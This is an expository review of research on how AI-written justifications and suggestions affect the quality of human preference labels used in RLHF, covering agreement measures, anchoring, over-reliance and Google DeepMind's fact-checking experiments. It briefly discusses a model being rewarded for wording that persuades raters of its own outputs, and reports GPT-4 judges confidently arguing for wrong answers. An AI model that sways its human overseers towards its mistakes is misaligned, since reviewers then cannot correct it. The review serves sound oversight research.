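# AI-written justifications and the quality of human preference feedback

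## How preference labels are collected and how their quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people would probably prefer. Paid workers compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions to adjust the language model. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three: imitating example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Preference training is used for qualities that a program cannot check, such as whether a story is engaging.

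Comparing outputs can be hard because a response may run to several hundred words, cite sources that people don't have time to check, and contain an error as small as one wrong date. To help, developers can have a language model write a justification, such as a recommendation with reasons or a list of faults. Justifications could make people's judgments more accurate, consistent and considered. They could also lead people to accept the language model's mistakes, which training would then pass on to the model being trained.

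### From the labeler's screen to the trained model

A preference query shows a person, called a labeler, two or more outputs and asks which is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at the AI company Anthropic. The labeler typed a request, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, and marked how strong the preference was. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. The researchers discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength. These comparisons became known as HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless".

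*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset from Nvidia. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two explaining their rating. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

A label records only a comparison. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the chosen response just needs to be preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

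Suppose a user asks who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Response A names Marie Curie, for physics, in 1903. Response B gives a longer and livelier account of Curie's life but puts the first prize in 1911, the year of the second one. The labeler picks A. A reward model, usually a language model altered to put out a single number, learns to score responses so that the scores predict such choices. The usual rule for turning scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

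P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. For each label, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty. If 73 of every 100 labelers pick A, the average is lowest when the difference is about 1.

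Random mistakes by labelers move the votes towards an even split and narrow the gap between the scores, but A stays ahead. If most labelers instead make the same mistake, because B reads well and few people check the date, B comes out ahead, and hiring more labelers of the same kind will not help.

In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Flaws in the reward model therefore affect text that no labeler sees. For example, Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly preferred a confident, well-written answer with subtle errors about US presidential elections to one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written the preferred answer by hand, and its unfamiliar style may partly explain the failure. But they had also not expected labelers to check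 many facts, and labelers often preferred responses with broken web links.

### What a justification contains

A justification is model-written text shown with the query to help the labeler decide. For the Nobel question, it might include a verdict ("A is better"), reasons ("B gives the year of the second prize") and evidence, meaning material the labeler can check, such as a quotation from the official list of physics laureates with a link to it. A critique is a justification that points out faults in an output, such as "the date in the second sentence is wrong". It does not have to compare outputs.

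In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind whose output had five parts: search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning about each claim, judgments of accuracy and a confidence score. They could show labelers any selection of these parts. The choice matters because a labeler can copy a judgment without reading further, but has to draw their own conclusion from a quotation. Quotations can also mislead if they come from a poor source or omit an important sentence, and the team warned its labelers about this.

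It also matters which model wrote the justification. The DeepMind assistant checks sentences written by a separate model, Gemini, Google's chatbot. In other designs, the model being judged writes the justification for its own output. A separate assistant may miss the same errors as the model it checks, particularly if both were trained on similar data, but its training need not favor one response over another. When a model justifies its own output, training that rewards approved outputs also rewards whatever wording led raters to approve them.

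### Four measures of label quality

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes three kinds of reliability that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff distinguished: accuracy (labels match a given standard), reproducibility (different people give the same label) and stability (one person gives the same label again). Research on preference labels measures reproducibility as agreement between labelers and stability as test-retest consistency. Some studies also look for signs that the labeler thought about the choice.

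Measuring accuracy requires a reference label, an answer that the researchers treat as correct. Jain and colleagues had reference labels from high-quality raters marking 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate, and they counted how often ordinary labelers matched them. This works for factual questions, but many preference queries have no correct answer to compare against. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, labelers disagreed a good deal even when they understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent, especially over pairs of similar outputs. A researcher can use an expert's choice as the reference, but accuracy then means agreement with that expert, even where the expert is wrong.

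Agreement is how often two labelers give the same answer to the same query. Preference collections report it more often than any other figure because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. Two labelers choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time, so many researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement equals the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. A weighted form of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

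High agreement can mean that all the labelers made the same mistake. If five labelers read the same wrong verdict and all follow it, agreement is perfect and accuracy is zero, so a justification can raise agreement without improving quality. Labelers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections with several labelers per pair and found diverging preferences in over 30% of the examples. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague request. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and labelers reasonably split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

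Filtering makes agreement figures even harder to compare. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their Nvidia collection, but they calculated it after keeping only the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs where those three still differed widely. The figures were 0.27 and 0.39 in the two unfiltered collections that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Test-retest consistency is how often a labeler gives the same answer when shown the same query again later. A low rate shows that some answers don't reflect a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a labeler who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that people often form a preference only when asked for one. A labeler who consistently misreads the question,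 for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative", will still score well on this measure. An AI-written justification can also inflate the score, because a labeler who follows the same verdict both times will repeat the same answer. Test-retest data are scarce because few preference collections show a labeler the same item again.

Signs of thought are the least precise of the four measures. Labeling time is easy to log, but *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of people labeling the sentiment of tweets, found no relation between working speed and agreement. Tweets are short, so the result may not apply to long responses. A justification makes time an even less reliable sign of thought, because reading it takes time whether or not the labeler considers it.

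Researchers learn more from written reasons, but labelers may leave out what influenced their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier Nvidia collection, only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned features that the researchers classed as sycophantic, such as echoing the user's own views. Earlier research had found that both substantially influence people's choices. The Nvidia researchers attribute the low figures to their instructions to judge substance. But the figures would be the same if labelers had been swayed by style and then written about correctness.

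### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A labeler who sees an AI-written justification can trust it too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

| | Labeler ends up right | Labeler ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
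| Model is wrong | Appropriate self-reliance | Over-reliance, if the labeler would have done better without help |

Some labelers who share the model's mistake would have made it anyway. One way to identify them is to ask labelers for an answer, show them the model's, and ask again. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) classifies a change from a right first answer to a wrong final one, after wrong advice, as over-reliance. Jain and colleagues instead compared labelers who had help with labelers who had none. If 40 in 100 unaided labelers misjudge an item, and 55 in 100 misjudge it after reading a mistaken verdict, the verdict accounts for 15 of the 55 errors.

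Whether AI-written justifications improve labelers' overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a justification raises accuracy by 10 points on items the model gets right and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. If the model is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 4 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If it is right 60% of the time, overall accuracy falls by 2 points. An overall accuracy figure can therefore hide how strongly justifications sway labelers, and the same design can look helpful with a strong model and harmful with a weaker one.

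### How reliable labels are without help

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and labelers picked the same response about 63% of the time in a sample of about 320 comparisons from a collection of some 160,000. They suspected the sample was poor because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. They had spot-checked how well labelers wrote, expecting good writers to be good judges, but had not selected labelers for agreement.

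Teams that worked more closely with their labelers got somewhat higher agreement rates. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time, ranging from 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group that took no test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening cannot explain why these projects had higher agreement than Anthropic's. Closer supervision also has limits, since researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

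The form of the question also affects the answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) allowed ties and compared one person's choice with the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie; random choices would score roughly 55% under that rule. The study also collected scores for the same responses one at a time, on a seven-point scale. The order implied by the scores matched the direct comparison in only 41% of cases. Most mismatches were a tie under one method and a choice under the other, but in about 14% of all comparisons the preferred response was reversed.

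Fewer studies report how often labelers agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). Someone who chose one answer with 80% probability each time would also repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

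Because the sample is small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, and chance alone could explain the gap between strong and slight preferences. The queries also depended on how much personalization people like, and people naturally change their minds about that. Still, the researchers found the slight preferences too unstable for testing their reward model and kept only the strong ones.

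Collecting several labels per query and taking the majority helps, but less than one might expect. In the summarization project, the majority of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for one. On DeepMind's fact-checking task, individual labelers without help matched the reference label for 75.1% of sentences, and the majority of five or six matched it for 80.6%. If five labelers each erred independently a quarter of the time, their majority would be correct about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that labelers tend to make the same mistakes. Less consistent labelers can also differ systematically from the rest. In a collection of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed, the less consistent half of the labelers rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

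Adding more labelers cannot fix shared errors like these, but a justification might. Justifications may supply what labelers miss, such as a fact they did not know, information they had no time to search for, or a fault late in a long response. If so, labelers should become more accurate where the model is right and lose little accuracy where it is wrong, because they can check what they read. Justifications may instead persuade labelers even when the justifications are wrong. In that case, labelers should move towards the model's answer whether or not it is right, and their accuracy will rise and fall with the model's.

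## Showing labelers the AI's own judgment

The most direct way to help a labeler is to show them an AI's answer. Developers can do this before or after the labeler chooses, with or without the AI's reasons. The order affects the labels, and it also affects what researchers can learn, because a labeler who answers first leaves a record of what they thought without help.

### Advice after a disagreement

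Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could replace human labelers. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, labelers agreed with GPT-4 in 85% of cases and with each other in 81%.

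When a labeler's choice differed from GPT-4's, a notice appeared: "Here is a judgment that disagrees with your choice. Is it reasonable?" Below it were GPT-4's verdict and reasons, along with three buttons. The labeler had to click one to accept the judgment as reasonable but keep their choice, accept it as reasonable and change their choice, or reject it as wrong. In the researchers' example, a user had asked for headlines about bio-energy that dealt carefully with ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 pointed out that none of the headlines in the labeler's preferred answer mentioned ethics, a claim a labeler can check in seconds.

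Labelers called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases. This includes the 34% in which they were willing to change their choice and the 41% in which they kept it.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better ones. They found that people were willing to change their choices, but did not check whether the new choices were more accurate. They also had no control group of labelers who were asked to reconsider without seeing a judgment. In the study of personalized ChatGPT answers described earlier, participants reversed 32% of their choices after three days without any advice. That delay was much longer than in MT-Bench, but the result shows why the 34% should be compared with a baseline. Labelers who disagree with GPT-4 may also include many who had misread something or faced a close call, and who would therefore be especially likely to change their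 minds.

Labelers who agreed with GPT-4 did not see its judgment, so the study could not measure how many of them would have given up a good choice after reading an argument for the other answer. GPT-4 could write such arguments. When the researchers showed it two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, it preferred whichever came first, and both times it explained that the winner was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. (The main analysis treated such reversals as ties.) In another test, GPT-4 wrote several lines of working to show that an inequality had 20 integer solutions, and it marked down the answer that correctly gave 19. A labeler could find either judgment reasonable without being better informed.

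Experiments with known answers give some idea of whether the MT-Bench changes were improvements. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own, much as in MT-Bench. They switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. Even so, their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the AI's advice from the start.

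*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People who had disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. With two possible answers, switching at those rates improves accuracy if the AI is right in more than 37% of disagreements (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.34)). In the ten datasets, it was right in about 60%. If MT-Bench labelers behaved similarly, GPT-4's judgments probably did more good than harm on questions with a correct answer, but many MT-Bench questions, such as requests for a travel blog post, don't have one.

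### Suggestions before the choice

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with a control group. They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. Labelers read a quotation from a community discussion and marked the themes it touched on, which is a different task from answering a preference query. Most of the experiment used 200 quotations from New Yorkers discussing Covid vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each quotation.

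The control group saw only the quotation. A second group also saw a list of labels chosen by GPT-4 under the words "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list under "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth group got a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. None of the groups saw reasons for the labels. The researchers repeated the text version with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and with quotations from Boston.

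The researchers had expected suggestions to save time but found no saving. Labelers took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. Only the aided groups had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, which may account for part of the increase.

Labelers with suggestions felt they understood the New York task better and were more confident in their answers. But they did about as well as the control group on two check questions mixed into the task. Nearly everyone agreed on the answers to those questions, so they could identify labelers who were not paying attention but not those who had missed a subtle point.

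The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. In the control group, a majority of the five labelers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With GPT-4's suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. It was 65% for Llama's suggestions. All five labelers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 38% when the form highlighted them. Telling labelers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

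This changed which themes appeared to matter to the community. By majority vote, unaided labelers marked "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in only four quotations, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations on the list. Labelers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text marked it in 19, enough to tie for second place. A health department could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels about how to encourage vaccination.

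The suggestions also made the models look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds; a perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the control group's majority labels. The same labels from each model scored 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions.

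The experiment does not establish that the new labels were worse, because it had no independent expert labels to compare them with. Unaided workers had 20 labels to consider and may have overlooked some. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled what texts reveal about their writers, a model sometimes caught examples that people had missed. However, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either agreed with the unaided majority. The two models may have shared an interpretation of the labels that differed from people's. If so, checking one model's suggestions with the other would not reveal the difference.

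### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

An invented example shows how AI advice can make labels look better while making them worse. Suppose each query has two answers, one better than the other, and each labeler independently picks the better one 70% of the time. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A majority vote of three labelers is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

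Now the labelers see a verdict from an AI that is right 60% of the time. On each query, each labeler has a 50% chance of adopting the verdict and otherwise decides as before. A labeler is right 85% of the time when the AI is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), but only 35% of the time when the AI is wrong (0.5 × 0.7). Overall accuracy falls to 65% (0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 35%). The accuracy of the majority falls by more, to 67.6%, because the labelers tend to make the same mistakes. Yet agreement between them rises to 66.5%.

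The last column of this table repeats the calculation for an AI that is right 85% of the time.

| | No advice | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler is right | 70% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Majority of three is right | 78.4% | 67.6% | 84.1% |
| Two labelers with the same advice agree | 58% | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| A labeler with advice agrees with one without | 58% | 56% | 61% |

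Labelers who see the same advice agree with each other more, whether the advice helps or harms. Hiring more labelers doesn't correct the mistakes they share. The majority of a very large group of independent labelers would almost always be right, but if they all saw the weaker AI's advice, the majority would follow it on every query and be right only 60% of the time.

The example also reproduces the inflated scores that Schroeder and colleagues found. The weaker AI's true accuracy is 60%. It appears to be right 56% of the time when measured against the majority of three unaided labelers, and 85% of the time when the labelers have seen its verdicts.

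Judging by the bottom row, a better check is to have some people label the same queries without advice and measure how often they agree with those who had it. In the example, this agreement rises only when accuracy does. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) used a similar comparison. Labelers with suggestions agreed more with each other on one set of texts, a possible sign of bias. But a labeler with suggestions agreed with one without as often as two labelers without suggestions agreed with each other, so the suggestions probably hadn't biased the labels much. The check fails if the AI and the unaided labelers make the same mistakes, for instance because both favor longer answers.

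### Anchoring

People who see a value before they make a judgment tend to reason from it and end up closer to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and researchers usually trace the term to a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far people move. Someone who first estimates 20, sees a suggestion of 40 and settles on 30 has moved half the distance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists moved about half the distance to an AI's estimate on average, whether that estimate was better or worse than their own. The effect appeared stronger under time pressure.

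Following advice is sensible when the adviser knows more, so labelers who move toward the AI's judgment are not necessarily making a mistake. To see whether anchoring lowers quality, researchers need a comparison that the advice has not influenced. Berzak, Huang and colleagues made such a comparison in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), using parsers, which are programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. Five trained students at MIT worked on 360 sentences in rotating roles. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. Two more each corrected the output of a different parser. The fifth student ranked the three results wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from.

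Both parsers got about 82% of words fully right when scored against the analyses written from scratch, but 89% and 88% when scored against corrected versions of their own output. Schroeder and colleagues later found the same inflation with language models. The corrected analyses were also lower in quality. In blind rankings, judges preferred the human-written analysis to the corrected parser output in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. The preference was strongest (74% to 85%) where a student had accepted an answer that only one parser gave, and the judges were closer to evenly split where both parsers had given the accepted answer.

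In other projects, suggestions were harmless or helpful. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, had people correct the output of a highly accurate parser. This made the work faster and the results more consistent, with no loss of quality. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggested labels for tweets agreed with each other more and labeled more accurately. They rejected many of the model's mistakes, which were often easy for a person to spot. For example, the model misread an off-topic tweet because it contained the word "measures".

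Suggestions therefore seem safest when the model is usually right and its mistakes are obvious. In preference queries, its mistakes are often not obvious, since a labeler can easily miss a wrong date in a long, fluent response.

### Who corrects the AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which mistakes people catch and who is more likely to catch them. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure attributed to an AI, and workers judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors, and had expert answers for every table.

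Workers caught 82% of figures with a typing error and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen to spot the error. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

About half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while accepting one took a single click. This group rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. In a simple comparison, the group was slightly more accurate than the other workers, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for workers' characteristics. In preference labeling, agreeing and disagreeing with the AI should therefore take equal effort. If labelers must write a reason only when they reject a verdict, some will accept verdicts they doubt.

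Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more negative views were more accurate overall, because they caught enough additional errors to outweigh the additional correct figures they rejected. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics may explain their accuracy. Labelers who choose to work on AI projects may also be less skeptical than average.

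Beck and colleagues also tried a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers, and they varied whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Neither had a clear effect. But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made them more likely to override an AI and raised their accuracy. Beck and colleagues' bonus may have been too weak an incentive because most workers would not get it, or the emissions task may have been too hard for extra effort to matter. They had no group without suggestions, so they can't tell how many of the missed errors were due to over-reliance.

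### Deciding before seeing advice

If an early suggestion anchors people, an obvious remedy is to have them answer before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs with 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor.

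Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers call these last three designs *cognitive forcing*, because they interrupt the habit of accepting a suggestion without thinking. The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
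|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. But forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, and people without any AI still did far better on those questions. Forcing also left overall accuracy nearly unchanged. The figures imply that its gains where the AI was wrong came with a loss of roughly five points where the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

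Yan (2026) tested the effect of order more directly in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers in China read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. One group answered first and could revise after seeing an AI recommendation, while another saw the recommendation before answering. Half of the recommendations matched an answer key written with the help of experts, and half were deliberately misleading.

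When the recommendation was misleading, answering first multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by 1.91. For example, if 40% of the people who saw the recommendation first had been right, 56% of those who answered first would have been. When the recommendation was good, answering first multiplied the odds by 0.82, which would turn 70% into 66%. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could range from a substantial loss to a small gain. A loss is plausible, because people may cling to their own first answer just as they cling to an AI's.

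Even a small loss would matter if the AI is usually right. If the figures from the two examples hold and the AI is right 80% of the time, answering first would gain 16 points on the 20% of queries the AI gets wrong and lose 4 points on the rest, so the effects would cancel out. The case for answering first is strongest when the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are especially serious.

Answering first also preserves the labeler's unaided choice, which is useful even if the final label is no better. Partly for this reason, *WhoSaidIt* reveals the model's labels only after people have recorded their own. Developers can then see which labels people changed after seeing the AI's, and train on the original ones if the changes look harmful. But recording a choice commits labelers to it less than it seems to, since *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that they often don't notice when researchers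 secretly swap their choice for the opposite one.

Berger and colleagues argue against ever showing people the AI's advice. In their method, a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In simulations using existing data, this method beat showing people the advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It did 10 points better when the AI was right and 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, and it did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

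In preference labeling, this method can miss a polished answer with a hidden error, because the answer may fool both the AI and the first labeler, and then nobody else looks at it. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a design for extracting information from historical documents, instead gives reviewers two conflicting model outputs. This keeps reviewers from simply accepting the output in front of them, but it helps only where the models disagree.

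### Bias when several answers are defensible

In the experiments with emissions tables and faces, advice counts as harmful when it moves people away from the correct answer, but many preference queries have no correct answer. Even Yan's answer key gave only what experts considered the most defensible response to each scenario. Researchers can instead compare the distribution of labelers' votes as well as the winning label, as *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) does. By that standard, advice introduces bias if it changes the distribution, even when every individual vote remains defensible.

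The earlier example of the gold and silver necklaces shows why this matters for training. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers prefer the long answer and 40 prefer the short one. An AI recommends the long one, and half of the labelers follow it regardless of their own view, so the split becomes 80 to 20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40) to 1.39 (the logarithm of 80/20). No labeler has made a factual mistake, but the reward model learns that people favor the long answer more than three times as strongly as they do. If the AI tends to recommend long answers, the same distortion will appear across thousands of queries.

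Advice can also hide that a question is close. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people who weren't paid for accuracy declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. If advice affects labelers similarly when they answer preference queries, they will report fewer ties and slight preferences, and developers will lose a way to identify queries on which people have no firm view.

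The unaided distribution may not always be the right target, because labelers work quickly and some of their choices reflect things they failed to notice. The labeler who learned that the bio-energy headlines ignored ethics may have changed to an answer they would have preferred all along. Schroeder and colleagues argue that because people are likely to adopt the model's understanding of a label, researchers who use its suggestions need to be confident that this understanding is more correct than the labelers' own. For preference data, the equivalent question is whether labelers would stand by the new choice after checking the AI's reasons, which they can't do if they see only its verdict. GPT-4's judgments in MT-Bench did include reasons, but the study did not compare them with verdicts alone, so its results don't show the effect of the reasons separately from the effect of learning what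 GPT-4 preferred.

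## Which parts of a justification help: Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

To find out which parts of a justification help, Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of labelers different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores from the fact-checking assistant described earlier. They compared each group with labelers who had no help.

### The task and the assistant

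The labelers judged whether a single sentence from a Gemini response was accurate, rather than comparing outputs. They could search the web. In an example from the paper, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," referring to phosphorus and nitrogen. Labelers could also call a sentence "Unsupported" or "Disputed", but the researchers counted both as "Inaccurate".

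The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each one, and the majority verdict became the reference label. The assistant's own verdicts matched 87.7% of these labels, while ordinary labelers matched 75.1%.

The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. Given a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it first separates the claim that strawberries contain the vitamin from the claim that they provide a large share of what a person needs. It then searches the web and picks out useful quotations, which a program checks word for word against the search results. Next, it explains what the quotations imply for each claim. In this example, the relevant figures are that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. Finally, it gives a verdict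 on each claim and on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The assistant does all this 50 times for each sentence. After the researchers discard badly formatted attempts, an average of about 33 remain. The most common verdict becomes the assistant's verdict, and the share of attempts that reached it becomes the confidence score. If 20 of 33 attempts end in "Accurate", the verdict is "Accurate" with 61% confidence. Labelers see only one of the attempts that reached the most common verdict, so unless they also see the score, they can't tell that 13 others reached a different one.

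The assistant's confidence scores tracked its accuracy fairly well. On the 280 sentences with scores of 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, which made it less accurate than the labelers it was helping, whose unaided majority vote was right 71% of the time. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these sentences. On the rest, the assistant was right about 92% of the time, so labelers could add little.

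### What each part did

The experiment split participants into ten groups of about 72, with each person in only one. One group had no help. Another saw only the assistant's search results, and a third saw the search results and the quotations the assistant had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, ranging from the verdict alone to the full output. The last group saw two outputs, one with the case for the sentence being accurate and the other with the case against, both complete except for confidence scores. The researchers warned everyone who had help that the assistant could be wrong.

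The table shows how often individual labelers matched the reference label on the 280 sentences.

| What labelers saw | All sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
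| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(A figure caption in the paper puts accuracy without help at 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the paper's other results. The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

Seeing the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts together raised labelers' accuracy most when the assistant was right, by about 15 points, and lowered it most when the assistant was wrong, by about 16. The two effects nearly canceled out because the assistant was wrong on four in ten of these sentences. Adding the confidence score made little difference. Labelers were right 84% of the time when the assistant was right but still did significantly worse than unaided labelers when it was wrong, evidently because a low score did not make them cautious enough.

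Labelers who saw only search results and evidence gained 8 points when the assistant was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. Selecting quotations seems to have mattered, since search results alone had no clear effect even though labelers spent the longest on them. The two opposed outputs also had no clear effect, whether the assistant was right or wrong. This was a weak test of two-sided explanations, because the outputs contained twice as much text as any other form of help and the team had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

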